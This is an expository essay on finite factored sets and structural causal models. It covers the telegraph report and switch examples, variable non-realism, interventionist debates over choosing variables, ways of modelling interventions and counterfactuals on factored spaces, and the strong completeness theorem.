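The report model has the arrows X → Z, X → Y and Z → Y, while the switch model has only X → Z and Y → Z. In the report model, substituting for Z gives Y = X ⊕ U₂ ⊕ X = U₂. Both models therefore have the reduced form X = U₁, Y = U₂, Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂, and the noise construction turns both into the two-coin space with the same three variables. However, an intervention that changes the arriving bit, Z, would change Y only in the report model.

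Ordering by structural time always returns the switch model. The history of Y is strictly contained in that of Z, so Y must come before Z, and the only possible orders are X, Y, Z and Y, X, Z. In both orders, X and Y have no parents and Z needs both as parents. If the source was the report model, the recovered graph shows the report of an error as a cause of the error.

The function method can find the report model if we ignore structural time. If we take the variables in the order X, Z, Y, factor 2 first appears in Z, and X and Z together determine Y. The order Y, Z, X gives a third SCM that fits the same three functions, with X = Z ⊕ Y. The method fails if Z comes first, because Z depends on both factors and does not determine either coin.

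Choosing a different grid doesn't help. With X and Z as the axes, the recovered graph is X → Y ← Z, which lacks the report model's arrow from X to Z. The distribution also wouldn't factorize over this grid unless the fault happened to flip exactly half of all bits.

The problem arises because V₃ has no noise of its own in the report model, which is otherwise the same as the earlier cancellation example. Letting the comparing device sometimes make a mistake (U₃ = 1) restores that noise. Structural time then no longer puts Y before Z, and the function method succeeds only in the order X, Z, Y, which returns the report model. This works however rare the mistakes are, as long as the space has a factor for them.

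The row-factor construction also keeps the report model's graph, because it gives Y its own row factors even when the device is perfect. But as with the rain sensor, the device's accuracy then depends on the probabilities of the rows and no longer on the space.

### Garrabrant's case against taking the variables as given

Garrabrant objects that Pearl's method of causal inference takes its list of variables as given. In his view, obtaining "a collection of variables" is already a good deal of the work. He gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then bases all further reasoning on the wrong variables. In MIRI's slides for the talk on factored sets, he calls taking the variables as given "cheating".

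In the two-coin space, a fixed list of variables can hide the causal structure. Suppose the first coin shows 1 with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3, and we record only X and Z. Z is 1 in 30% of cases when X is 0 and in 70% when X is 1. The variables are dependent, but with only two nodes, we can't use d-separation to determine whether X causes Z, Z causes X, or something else causes both.

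Garrabrant treats X ⊕ Z as a variable too and asks whether X is independent of it. It is, because X ⊕ Z is the second coin, which shows 1 in 30% of cases whatever X is. If this is not a coincidence, X and X ⊕ Z have disjoint histories. X is a function of Z and X ⊕ Z, so its history must lie inside the history of Z, by the same argument that Mayer uses for sums. The histories of X and Z can't be equal, because then the history of X ⊕ Z would lie inside that of X while sharing no factor with it, and X ⊕ Z would be constant. So X comes strictly before Z. Z fails the same test, because X ⊕ Z is 1 in 39% of cases when Z is 0 and in 22% when Z is 1.

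The same argument puts Y before Z on the telegraph line, even if Y is the device's report. This order is wrong if Y is the physical report, which the device produces only after the bit arrives, but correct if Y is the information in the report, because whether the line has a fault is settled before the bit arrives.

Garrabrant chooses the second reading. In the interview with Filan, he calls his position "variable non-realism" and suggests that it is the biggest philosophical difference between his framework and Pearl's. On this view, nothing about a variable is real beyond the information it carries, so if two variables are copies of each other, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third variable takes as an input. The two telegraph models differ on this question. In the switch model, Z takes Y as an input, while in the report model, Z takes U₂, which Y copies later. Because Y and U₂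 are the same function on the space, a strict non-realist would say that the translation has lost nothing.

Garrabrant's motive for this position is practical. He wants to model agents that reason about themselves or that other agents simulate, where an agent and a simplified description of it appear in the same model. In a graph, it is unclear which of the two should have the outgoing arrows. In a factored space, both are variables, and the simplified description is a function of the full one, so it never comes later than the full one.

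Garrabrant is right that the list of variables is an input to causal inference, but his own method has a similar input. It starts from a set of distinguishable worlds, and someone has to decide which worlds to distinguish. If the telegraph operator recorded only Z, there would be two observable worlds and one non-constant variable, so there would be nothing to order. In a translation from an SCM, the grid is also an input. Garrabrant adds in a footnote that Pearl's difficulty with exact functions applies only when there are no data from interventions.

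### Variables that one can set separately

The main philosophical defence of choosing variables in advance relies on interventions. James Woodward's interventionism defines causes by what would change if someone intervened on them. In the definition Eberhardt quotes, x is a direct cause of z, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on x would change z while other interventions hold the other variables in the set fixed.

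Direct causes are defined relative to a set of variables, so changing the set can change which variables count as direct causes. In the report model with the list X, Y, Z, the sent bit X is a direct cause of the report Y, because changing X while holding the arriving bit Z fixed changes whether the two bits differ. With the list X, Y, X is not a direct cause of Y, because Z is no longer held fixed and changes along with X, so the report stays the same.

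Woodward later removed this relativity from his most general notion of a cause. Under the revised definition, x is a cause of z if x contributes to z relative to at least one set of variables, so X is a cause of Y in the report model whatever list we use. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) objects to the change, arguing that interventionism has the pragmatic goal of defining causal concepts that help us reason about deliberate manipulation.

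If direct causes depend on which variables we list, we need a way to tell good lists from bad ones. Woodward thinks some choices are better than others for causal analysis, and one of his criteria is that we should be able to manipulate the variables independently of one another. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes a related requirement, which it attributes to Woodward and several statisticians and epidemiologists, that interventions on a variable should not give misleading causal information.

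Total cholesterol fails this requirement. It is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which causes heart attacks, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents them, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind we raise. The parity of two coins has the same defect. We can change it by turning over either coin, but only turning over the first changes the outcome of a bet on the first coin.

Independent manipulability also counts against listing X, Y and Z together when Z is just the parity of two coins. If the three binary variables could be set separately, eight combinations of values would be possible, but only four are. On the telegraph line, by contrast, a saboteur could set the sent bit, the switch and the arriving bit separately, so listing all three is legitimate. The factored space is the same in both cases. It shows that Z equals X ⊕ Y in every world, but not whether this is a definition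 or a physical process that someone could interrupt.

Interventions can also settle the causal direction of an equation. We can rewrite Z = X ⊕ Y as Y = Z ⊕ X without changing which worlds satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* discuss another equation that can be solved for either of two quantities, where a constraint on which interventions are possible determines the causally correct form.

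### Whether manipulability picks out one list

In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes argues that the appeal to manipulation is partly circular. The example is two particles with independent positions P₁ and P₂, each of which stays where it is unless something moves it. One can also describe this system by C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂, since each pair of numbers determines the other. If the particles are at 2 and 3, then C is 7 and D is 8.

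Moving the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6, so an intervention on one position is an intervention on both C and D. Conversely, setting C to 1 while D stays at 8 moves the particles to −3 and 5, so an intervention on C alone changes both positions. Whether an action manipulates a single variable depends on which variables we list, so we can't use it to choose the list without some further reason to regard certain actions as simple.

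Physics seems to give a reason to treat the positions as the right variables here. The particles are in different places, and an action on C alone would have to coordinate changes to both at the same instant. Spirtes accepts that this may settle the choice in this example, but he doesn't think it generalizes. GDP and inflation do not occupy separate regions of space, and we usually don't know in advance which variable a law or a drug manipulates. One drug might change only LDL cholesterol, while another might change total cholesterol and leave the difference between LDL and HDL unchanged.

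The example also qualifies the earlier diagnosis of hidden common causes. With the particles as factors, C and D both have the history {1, 2}, and the function method fails in either order. But Spirtes denies that C and D have a hidden common cause, because causes come before their effects in his models, and C and D only redescribe the positions at the same moment. A failure of the function method may therefore indicate that the listed variables mix the underlying ones.

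In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends the result to linear SCMs and finds that the problem is quite general. The title alludes to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the colour "grue". Grue seems to be a contrived mixture of green and blue, but someone who started with the contrived colours could define green and blue as mixtures of them. X, Y and Z have the same symmetry, since each is the parity of the other two.

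Eberhardt also asks whether a preference for simpler causal systems could help. One of Spirtes's examples suggests how it might. In it, A and B have independent noise and a single arrow A → B, where B is three times A plus noise. If we instead describe the system by 2A + B and A + 2B, then once the system settles, each depends on the other, so the graph has a loop, and their noise is correlated. A preference for graphs without loops and for independent noise would favour describing the system by A and B.

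Independent noise may also help make Woodward's criterion precise. The philosopher David Danks suggested to Woodward that variables are independently manipulable when their noise terms are independent, as if nature were intervening on each separately. A factored space provides something close to this, except that the independence is between the factors. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (2022) applies a similar idea to data, using a representation in independent components to detect ill-defined variables.

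Other critics doubt that interventionism can constrain its choice of variables at all. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues that without effective constraints, Woodward's theory either fails to favor high-level explanations over low-level ones or favors explanations that are too high-level. *The Problem of Logically Complex Causes* identifies a difficulty with Woodward's definition of an intervention when a model includes disjunctive variables, such as "at least one coin shows 1". A factored space contains every such variable, so an interventionist can't simply include them all in a model.

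In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant says that one can view a factored set as a theory of intervention. Each world is a list of entries, so one can imagine changing one entry and leaving the others alone. For him, then, the factors are what one can change separately, and a variable such as Z changes only because its factors do.

This suggests a reply to the telegraph example. If someone can tamper with the report without changing the arriving bit, then the report is wrong in some possible worlds, and the space should include them. As we saw with the device that makes mistakes, adding a factor for this tampering lets us recover the report model. In the switch model, a factor U₃ for tampering with the switch gives Y = U₂ ⊕ U₃ and Z = X ⊕ Y. Tampering now affects the arriving bit as well, so Y still comes before Z, and we recover the switch model.

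The reply works, but to add the right factor we must already know what someone could change separately and what else would change with it. Interventionists use this knowledge to choose variables and structural functions. A non-realist about variables can put it into the factors instead, but still needs it for the model to distinguish a switch from a report.

### Marking the list on the space

The simplest way to preserve an SCM's list of variables is to mark them on the factored space. If we mark X and Z on the two-coin space, the recovery procedure gives X → Z, and we know that the second coin is noise. If we also mark Y, it becomes a node, and the graph has to represent how Y depends on X given Z. On an unmarked space, we can still find any variable's history and compare any two variables in time, but we have no reason to choose any one of the 16,383 lists over another.

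The marks have to distinguish the variables individually. The single function O that Garrabrant and colleagues use for the variables of interest is not enough, because we can't tell from it whether the SCM had two named variables or three. For each of the four lists in the two-coin space, O takes a different value in every world, so the four versions of O differ only in how their values are named. O preserves the list only if each of its values remains a tuple with one labelled entry per variable.

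A marked list still doesn't distinguish the report model from the switch model, because the same three functions have the same three names in both. Recording the causal order as well would distinguish them, because the function method returns the report model for the order X, Z, Y and the switch model for X, Y, Z. In the earlier rain detector example, the order still left two choices of parents, so we would have to record the arrows themselves.

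## What happens to interventions

An intervention replaces a structural function, but the noise construction keeps only the reduced form. Garrabrant and colleagues do not define a substitute for the do-operator. They mention interventions once, remarking that graph-based methods model them successfully.

A factored space does allow a simpler kind of change, in which we change one entry of a world and keep the others. The result is always another world, because every list of entries is a world. In the hospital example, we can raise a patient's toughness from 4 to 7 this way, but we can't give her the medicine this way, because M is not a factor. We may still be able to reproduce the effect of do(M=1) by changing the right entries.

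### Changing a variable's own noise

Suppose we have marked which factor is each named variable's own noise. We can then evaluate do(X=x) in a world ω in two steps.

1. Change the entry for X's own noise so that X takes the value x, and keep all the other entries of ω.
2. Read off the named variables in the new world, ω′.

Suppose a severe patient in the hospital got the medicine and has a toughness of 7. Her world, written as (U_S, U_M, U_R), is (1, 0, 7). To evaluate do(M=0), we change U_M to 1, which gives (1, 1, 7). In this world she is still a severe case, but she does not get the medicine. She does not recover, because an untreated severe patient needs a toughness of at least 9.

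The rule always agrees with the SCM. Since ω′ is a world, all the original structural equations hold in it. X's own noise enters only X's structural function, so every other variable Vⱼ has the same noise in ω′ as in ω:

Vⱼ(ω′) = Fⱼ(ωⱼ, values of Vⱼ's parents in ω′), and X(ω′) = x.

These are the equations of the intervened model with the noise of ω. The graph has no loops, so the equations have exactly one solution, and the values in ω′ must be that solution. So when several entries would work in the first step, it doesn't matter which we choose. For instance, we can make a treated severe patient recover by choosing any toughness from 6 to 10, and S, M and R will have the same values.

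This proof doesn't use probabilities, so the rule holds in each world separately. We get the effect of an intervention by averaging over all worlds, and a counterfactual by averaging over the worlds that fit the evidence. Under do(M=1), half the patients are severe cases and toughness keeps its distribution, so 70% recover, as in the SCM. If a severe patient got the medicine and recovered, her world is one of (1, 0, 6) to (1, 0, 10). Under do(M=0), these worlds become (1, 1, 6) to (1, 1, 10). She recovers in the last two, so her probability of recovery under do(M=0) is 40%, again as in the SCM.

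The marks are essential, because we could also make M equal to 1 by changing U_S. Whenever the doctors follow their usual policy, that change would turn a mild case into a severe one. After it, 90% of patients would be severe cases and 54% would recover. This is the same misleading figure that the hospital's records give for treated patients. (The two figures agree exactly because half of all cases are severe.)

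The rule still works when there is a hidden common cause, as long as X also has a factor that enters no other function. On the days when Anna and Bo take the train, Anna is late if she oversleeps (U₁ = 1) or the train is late (C = 1). To evaluate do(A=1), we set U₁ to 1 and leave C alone. Bo is then late on 60% of days, which is correct. The graph A → B gave 86.7%.

### Recovering the structural functions

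The first step of the rule can fail if no entry for X's own noise produces the value x. We call X settable if, in every world and for every value x, some entry produces x. All three hospital variables are settable. For example, a toughness of 1 prevents recovery and a toughness of 10 ensures it, whatever S and M are.

If every named variable is settable, the marks are enough to recover the whole SCM from the factored space. To recover the structural function of X, we fix an entry u for X's own noise and choose any values for the other named variables. We can always find a world with this combination by going through the other variables in causal order and adjusting each one's own noise until the variable has its chosen value. None of these adjustments changes u or an earlier variable. In that world, X has the value that its structural function assigns to u and the chosen values of its parents.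 Repeating this for all combinations gives a complete table for X, and X's parents are the named variables that the table depends on.

The proof uses the causal order to show that the worlds exist, but we can look them up without knowing the order. The cancellation example shows how much looking up these worlds can tell us beyond the histories. Its reduced form is V₁ = U₁, V₂ = U₁ ⊕ U₂ and V₃ = U₂ ⊕ U₃, so the history of V₃ is {U₂, U₃}, which omits U₁ even though V₁ is a parent of V₃. Suppose we know that U₃ is V₃'s own noise, and look only at worlds with U₃ = 0.

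| V₁ | V₂ | U₂ in the only such world | V₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

V₃ changes with V₁ when V₂ stays the same, so the arrow V₁ → V₃ belongs in the graph.

Settability is a stronger condition than Mayer's requirement that a model be purely probabilistic. A model meets this requirement if each variable's own noise makes a difference in some world. The sprinkler model meets it, but two of its variables are not settable.

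### Turning on the sprinkler in the rain

In the sprinkler model, R = U₁, S = (U₂ and not R), and W = ((R or S) and U₃). The own-noise rule works for most interventions.

| Intervention | Change | Where it works | Probability of wet grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(R=0) | U₁ to 0 | All worlds | 0.45 |
| do(R=1) | U₁ to 1 | All worlds | 0.9 |
| do(S=0) | U₂ to 0 | All worlds | 0.27 |
| do(S=1) | U₂ to 1 | Dry days only | Between 0.63 and 0.93 |
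| do(W=0) | U₃ to 0 | All worlds | 0 |
| do(W=1) | U₃ to 1 | Days with rain or the timer on | 1 |

The gap for do(W=1) is harmless. Nothing in the model depends on W, so we know that wetting the grass by hand leaves R and S unchanged.

The rule fails for do(S=1) when it rains, because the sensor then keeps the sprinkler off for either value of U₂. No other choice of entries would help, since none of the eight worlds has both rain and a running sprinkler. The rule covers only the 70% of days that are dry, which leaves the same range, from 0.63 to 0.93, that we found with row factors. In general, if the rule covers worlds with total probability q, it narrows the probability of any event under the intervention to a range of width 1 − q.

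SCMs with different answers lead to this same space. W's structural function must specify what happens when it rains and the sprinkler runs, and this may depend on U₃. If U₃ is binary, there are four possibilities.

| Grass with both rain and sprinkler | P(W=1) under do(S=1) |
|---|---|
| Wet if U₃ = 1 (the original "or") | 0.90 |
| Never wet (the "exclusive or") | 0.63 |
| Always wet | 0.93 |
| Wet if U₃ = 0 | 0.66 |

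All four SCMs have the same worlds, the same three variables on those worlds and the same noise term for each variable. They also give different answers about individual days. Suppose it rained and the grass was wet. If the sprinkler had been running too, the grass would certainly have been wet under the original function, but certainly not under the "exclusive or".

### Forcing the bit on the telegraph line

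The two telegraph models from the previous section fail in another way. In both, X = U₁ is the bit sent, Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂ is the bit that arrives, and Y = U₂. In one model, Y is a report of whether the two bits differ, and in the other it is a switch that flips the sent bit. Suppose U₁ is 1 with probability 0.2 and U₂ is 1 with probability 0.3.

| | Report model | Switch model |
|---|---|---|
| Own noise of Z | U₂ | None |
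| Own noise of Y | None | U₂ |
| P(Y=1) given Z=1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| P(Y=1) under do(Z=1) | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If a saboteur forces the arriving bit to 1, the comparing device reports a difference whenever the sent bit was 0, which is 80% of the time. This doesn't affect the switch, which is still on 30% of the time.

In the report model, the own-noise rule gives the right answer. To make Z equal to 1, we set U₂ to 1 when the sent bit is 0 and to 0 when it is 1. Since Y = U₂, Y is 1 in 80% of cases. In the switch model, Z has no noise of its own, so we can't use the rule in the 62% of cases where Z is 0. Changing U₂ as in the report model would move the switch. If we changed U₁ instead, Y would keep its correct probability of 0.3, but only because we had altered the sent bit, which the saboteur leaves alone.

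Even where the rule fails, the marks can be enough to answer the question. In a proof about ancestors, Mayer uses the fact that a variable's own noise can reach other variables only through that variable. In the switch model, Z depends on U₁ and U₂, which belong to X and Y, so Z must be a descendant of both X and Y. Since the graph has no loops, forcing Z changes neither X nor Y. This gives the correct probability of 0.3.

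Without the marks, structural time gives the switch model even if the space came from the report model. In that case, we would predict 0.3 when the true figure is 0.8.

Marking own noise requires only a label for each factor, but the labels are causal assumptions. Assigning U₂ to Z means that the randomness arises on the line and reaches the report through the arriving bit, while assigning it to Y means that the randomness arises in the switch. We cannot determine which is true from any distribution over the four worlds. In the garden, all four SCMs have the same labels, so marking own noise does not distinguish them.

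### Interventions on row factors

On a row-factored space, every node is settable. A node's own factors are its rows, and we give the node the value x by writing x into the row that its parents' values select. The parents do not depend on the node's rows, so their values and the selected row stay the same. The earlier proof then applies, with several own factors instead of one.

For do(S=1) on a rainy day, we set the row S₁ to 1. W₁₁, the row for rain with the sprinkler running, then determines whether the grass is wet. It contains a 1 with probability 0.9 under the original structural function and with probability 0 under the "exclusive or". Both SCMs still have the same space, but their distributions on it now differ.

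For each row, we have to take from the SCM the probability that the structural function returns each value when we feed it that row's setting of the parents, even if the setting never occurs. With these probabilities, the rows give the same distribution as the SCM under every intervention. Under do(X=x), the probability of a combination of values with X=x is a product with one term for each node except X. Each term is the probability that the row selected by the node's parents contains that node's value, and the SCM gives the same term.

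Mayer remarks that one can construct an SCM from a causal graph with probabilities so that interventions on the two agree. For details, Mayer cites Galhotra and Halpern and a 2023 bachelor's thesis, *Causality with Deterministic Relationships*. The thesis, which Mayer presents in *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, rebuilds the theory of finite factored sets from functions and Cartesian products instead of partitions. Mayer also shows there that Pearl's causal structures have analogues in the new setting.

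The two telegraph models also differ in their rows, and their graphs lead to different spaces. The report model has one row for X, two for Z and four for Y, which makes seven binary factors. The switch model has one for X, one for Y and four for Z, which makes six.

Independent rows require a larger space, which no longer contains facts about the structural functions, such as the independence on rainy days. They also give a wrong counterfactual on the telegraph line. Suppose that in the report model a 0 was sent and arrived as a 0. The line had no fault, so a 1 would certainly have arrived as a 1, but independent rows give this a probability of only 0.7.

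### Adding a factor for each intervention

Another way to make variables settable is to include the possibility of intervening among the worlds. For the sprinkler, we add a factor I with three values. If I is "idle", nobody interferes and S follows its usual structural function. If I is 0 or 1, someone forces the sprinkler off or on:

- S = U₂ and not R, if I is idle;
- S = I, otherwise.

Statisticians who follow Philip Dawid call such a variable a regime indicator. We keep the other structural functions and solve the equations again. The new space has 8 · 3 = 24 worlds, and in four of them it rains while the sprinkler runs. The grass is wet in two of these four worlds under the original function for W and in none of them under the "exclusive or", so the two SCMs now give different functions on the same factored space.

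On this space, intervening on S is the same as conditioning on I. Since I is a separate factor, learning that I=1 doesn't change the probabilities for the rain, the timer or U₃. P(W=1 | I=1) is therefore 0.9 with the original function and 0.63 with the "exclusive or". These figures don't depend on how often anyone interferes, so we can give the three values of I any positive probabilities. Conditioning on S=1 would still be a mistake, because it would mix days when someone forced the sprinkler on with dry days when the timer turned it on.

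We can also answer questions about individual days by changing I. For a day when it rained and the grass was wet, we take the worlds that fit this description with I idle, change I to 1, and read off W. The grass stays wet under the original function and becomes dry under the "exclusive or".

An indicator can represent interventions that don't fix the variable at a constant. Suppose someone disconnects the rain sensor but leaves the timer alone. We add a fourth value of I, for which S = U₂. Under the original function for W, the grass is wet exactly when U₃ = 1 and at least one of U₁ and U₂ is 1, so the probability of wet grass stays at 0.585. Under the "exclusive or", it falls to 0.45, because the rain and the sprinkler now sometimes coincide.

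Adding I changes the histories, but conditioning on I being idle recovers every original history and structural independence. This works because the worlds in which I is idle form a rectangle that is an exact copy of the original space. Without this conditioning, the histories can contain more information than before. Given R=1, the sprinkler's history is {I}, since only an intervention can turn the sprinkler on in the rain. With the original function for W, the grass has the history {3}, so the two are still structurally independent on rainy days. With the "exclusive or", the grass has the history {I, 3}, which shares I with the sprinkler's history, so they are not structurally independent.

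On the telegraph line, the factors for tampering with Y were already a kind of indicator. If we use an indicator I_Y for Y and add another, I_Z, for the arriving bit, structural time alone gives the right order. In the report model, someone who forces the arriving bit also changes the report, so the histories are

H(Z) = {1, 2, I_Z} and H(Y) = {1, 2, I_Z, I_Y},

and Z now comes strictly before Y. In the switch model, Y still comes first.

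If we give every named variable an indicator, each variable's own factors are its noise and its indicator, so every variable is settable by construction. The marks then determine the complete SCM. For the garden, this takes 8 · 3³ = 216 worlds, compared with 128 in the row-factored space. For larger graphs, the space with indicators is usually smaller, because each variable needs only one extra factor however many parents it has.

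The main drawback of an indicator is that we need the original structural functions to add it. To fill in the worlds where it rains and the sprinkler runs, we must know how W responds to a combination that never occurs without interference. The eight-world space alone doesn't contain this information, so we must add the indicators before discarding the functions. We also have to decide which variables each indicator affects directly. Letting I enter only the sprinkler's function assumes that nobody turns the sprinkler on by, say, putting a roof over the garden.

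### Counterfactable events

In 2022, Garrabrant proposed a notion of counterfactual for finite factored sets that starts from events instead of structural functions. Let T be a variable that records everything we care about. An event E is counterfactable relative to T if every variable that comes before E in structural time is structurally independent of T given E. This means that once we know E happened, how it came about gives no further information about T. E's place in structural time depends on its history, which is defined as the history of the variable that records whether E happens.

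To imagine such an event E in a world ω, we copy the values of the factors in E's history from any world in E and keep ω's values for all the other factors. We then read off T in the resulting world. Garrabrant proves that T is the same whichever world in E we copy from, because a different choice could change only factors that no longer affect T once E has happened.

Let T be W. The event that the grass gets water from at least one source has the history {1, 2}. It leaves three settings of U₁ and U₂, and in all of them the grass is wet exactly when U₃ is 1, so the event is counterfactable relative to W. It is not counterfactable relative to the rain, since the water may come from the rain or from the sprinkler.

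If T records the entire world, an event is counterfactable only when it fixes the entries of certain factors and leaves the rest free. "The sprinkler is running" is such an event, because it fixes U₁ at 0 and U₂ at 1. But imagining it in Garrabrant's way differs from do(S=1). The sprinkler's history includes the rain, so imagining the sprinkler running on a rainy day also changes the weather. It is never raining in the resulting worlds, whereas under do(S=1) it still rains on 30% of days.

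This is a general feature of the definition. If we draw a world at random and imagine a counterfactable event E in it, T ends up with the same distribution as if we had conditioned on E. For the running sprinkler, the grass is wet with probability 0.9, which is also the share of wet days among the days when the sprinkler runs. (The original SCM gives 0.9 under do(S=1) as well, but that depends on what the grass does when it gets water from both sources.)

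### Choosing a more specific event

The event E, "the sprinkler is off", is not counterfactable relative to the grass. The sprinkler can be off because of the rain, in which case the grass is probably wet, or because the timer is off on a dry day, in which case the grass is dry. Garrabrant thinks the problem is that E isn't specific enough, and he compares it to an image with a lower resolution than the monitor displaying it. He proposes replacing E with a more specific event that lies inside E, is counterfactable, and does not come later than E in structural time. This event still has to be chosen.

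For the sprinkler, two choices give familiar answers.

- We can draw a setting of U₁ and U₂ at random, with the probabilities that the settings have given S=0, and imagine that setting. The grass is then wet with probability 0.27/0.65, or 42%, as if we had conditioned on S=0. Garrabrant calls this an evidential counterfactual.
- We can imagine that the timer is off, U₂=0. This keeps the sprinkler off in any weather and leaves the rain alone. The grass is wet with probability 27%, as under do(S=0).

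For do(S=1), there is no event like "the timer is off". Every event contained in "the sprinkler is running" requires a dry day, so none depends on the timer alone.

The hospital's medicine has the same problem, although the own-noise rule handles it easily. To give everyone the medicine, we set U_M to 0 for severe cases and to 1 for mild ones. Neither value alone ensures M=1, so no event about U_M is a subset of "the patient gets the medicine". The own-noise rule can use different entries in different worlds, while Garrabrant's method must fix one event for all of them.

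Garrabrant defines causal counterfactuals for every node by building the space from a graph, with each node's response function as a single factor. Setting X to x then means imagining that X's response function is the constant function x. In the eight-world space, the timer gives the sprinkler only two response functions, "always off" and "on when it is dry". The first is constant, so do(S=0) works, but do(S=1) would need "always on", which the space lacks. A regime indicator supplies the missing function without adding a row for every setting of the parents.

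### Counterfactuals for decisions

Garrabrant developed the idea for decision theory, where an agent has to ask what would happen if it chose differently. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, so it conditions on the action. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, so it intervenes on the action. If every available action is a counterfactable event relative to the agent's utility, and the actions correspond to settings of nodes in a graph, Garrabrant shows that the two theories recommend the same action. (He assumes that the agent makes no observations before it chooses.)

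Garrabrant considers both ways of choosing the more specific event, conditioning and intervening, to be wrong in general. His example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two players who think similarly decide separately whether to cooperate. The players share only part of the reasoning behind their choices. Conditioning on one player's action treats all of that player's reasoning as evidence about the other player, while intervening on the action treats none of it as evidence. Garrabrant thinks the right event lies somewhere in between, and that finding it requires looking at how the agent reaches its decision.

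Real events may rarely be counterfactable. The causal history of a snowstorm includes most of the earlier weather on Earth, so an event that screened off its own history might have to describe nearly all of it. We can relax this requirement in several ways. In the prisoner's dilemma, we can take as given everything that happened before the players went to separate cells, which leaves much shorter histories. We can also use a coarser model of the world, or accept events that screen off only most of their history.

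## Independences that hold only for particular probabilities

Some independences in an SCM come from the exact probabilities of its noise, not from its graph or functions. In the earlier example of two fair coins, X₁ and X₂, the first coin is independent of the parity Z = X₁ ⊕ X₂, although the histories of X₁ and Z overlap. We can call a non-structural independence accidental if it holds in a distribution that factorizes over the space.

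Let p be the probability that X₁ is 0, and q the probability that X₂ is 0. The parity is then 0 with probability q when X₁ is 0, and with probability 1 − q when X₁ is 1, so

P(X₁=0, Z=0) − P(X₁=0) · P(Z=0) = p(1−p)(2q−1).

This difference is zero if the second coin is fair or if the first coin always shows the same side. The bias of the first coin doesn't otherwise affect whether the difference is zero. For X₁ and X₂, the same calculation gives pq − pq, which is zero for all p and q.

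### Accidental independences in translation

The example can be written as an SCM with X₁ = U₁ and Z = X₁ ⊕ U₂. The noise construction turns it into a space of four worlds. If we keep only the space and the variables, we no longer know that U₂ is fair, so we can't infer that X₁ and Z are independent. If we also keep the distribution, we can calculate that they are independent, but their histories still overlap. The histories show which independences would remain if the coins were biased.

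The row-factor construction makes more independences accidental. In its version of the rain example, the sprinkler and the wet grass are independent on rainy days only because the probability s that the sprinkler runs in the rain is exactly zero.

Whether this independence counts as accidental depends on the version of the theory. In the finite theory, a structural independence must hold in every factorizing distribution, including those with a positive s, so this one is accidental. Mayer's general theory considers only distributions with the same probability-zero events as a chosen reference measure. If s = 0 in the reference measure, then s = 0 in all of these distributions, and the independence is structural. An independence that requires a coin to be fair is still accidental in the general theory, because a fair coin and a biased one have the same probability-zero events.

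When we recover a graph from a factored space, the boundary method and the function method are both unaffected by accidental independences. Both include the edge X₁ → Z even if the second coin is fair. But a researcher with only data must apply the boundary method to statistical independences. With two fair coins and their parity, every pair is independent and any two variables determine the third. The method then makes the last variable in the ordering the child of the other two, so it gives three different graphs depending on which variable comes last.

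If we take X₁ and Z as the factors instead, their independence becomes structural, but the independence of the two coins becomes accidental. No factored-set model makes all three independences structural. If one did, X₁ would be structurally independent of X₂ and of Z, and so, by the composition rule, of the pair (X₂, Z). That pair determines X₁, so X₁ would be structurally independent of itself and therefore constant.

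### Strong completeness

The main theorem on structural independence requires an independence to hold in every factorizing distribution. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a small region is enough, a result they call strong completeness:

**If X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution of some non-empty open set of factorizing distributions, then X and Y are structurally independent given Z.**

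An open set contains, along with each of its distributions, all the factorizing distributions that are close enough to it.

The proof moves gradually from one distribution to another. Suppose the independence holds for every factorizing distribution within some small distance of Q, and let P be any factorizing distribution.

1. For each factor i and each number λ from 0 to 1, mix the two distributions of that factor: Rᵢ = (1−λ)Qᵢ + λPᵢ. Let R be the product of these mixtures. It equals Q at λ = 0 and P at λ = 1.
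2. With n factors, the probability of a world under R is a product of n terms, each of the form a + bλ. The probability of any event is a sum of such products, so it is a polynomial in λ of degree at most n.
3. For any values x, y and z, the difference R(x,z) · R(y,z) − R(x,y,z) · R(z) is therefore a polynomial of degree at most 2n. It is zero exactly when the independence holds for these values.
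4. For all small enough λ, R is close to Q, so the difference is zero. A polynomial with infinitely many roots is zero everywhere, so the difference is also zero at λ = 1, where R is P.

The independence thus holds in every factorizing distribution, and the main theorem makes it structural.

The first step mixes the factors separately because a mixture of two whole distributions need not factorize.

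Suppose both coins are fair under Q, and P changes only the second coin, so that it shows 0 with probability 0.9. Between Q and P, the second coin shows 0 with probability q = 0.5 + 0.4λ, and the difference between the joint probability and the product is 0.2λ. This difference is zero only at λ = 0, so any step from Q towards P destroys the independence.

The proof relies on the harder half of the main theorem, that overlapping histories produce a dependence in at least one distribution. The central step in Garrabrant and colleagues' proof of that half concerns two events A and B that are independent given C under every factorizing distribution. Let P and Q be two such distributions that differ in a single factor and give C a positive probability. Their average also factorizes, because they agree on all the other factors. Writing out the independence for P, for Q and for their average, and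 cancelling the common terms, gives

(P(A|C) − Q(A|C)) · (P(B|C) − Q(B|C)) = 0.

So a change in one factor can't alter the probabilities of both events. The rest of the proof shows that the history of an event consists of exactly the factors that can alter its probability. Another polynomial argument rules out the possibility that a factor in both histories alters one probability in some circumstances and the other only in different ones.

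The coins show how averaging P and Q creates a dependence. Let q be 0.51, and let the first coin always show 0 under P and always show 1 under Q. X₁ is constant under each distribution, so it is independent of Z. But Z = 0 has probability 0.51 under P and 0.49 under Q, so X₁ and Z are dependent in the average, where the first coin is fair.

### How rare accidents are

An accidental independence holds only where certain polynomials in the factor probabilities are zero. At least one of these polynomials is not zero everywhere, and the zeros of such a polynomial are known to have volume zero. For X₁ and Z, the possible pairs (p, q) form a square, and the independence holds on the line q = 1/2 and on the two edges where p is 0 or 1, which have no area.

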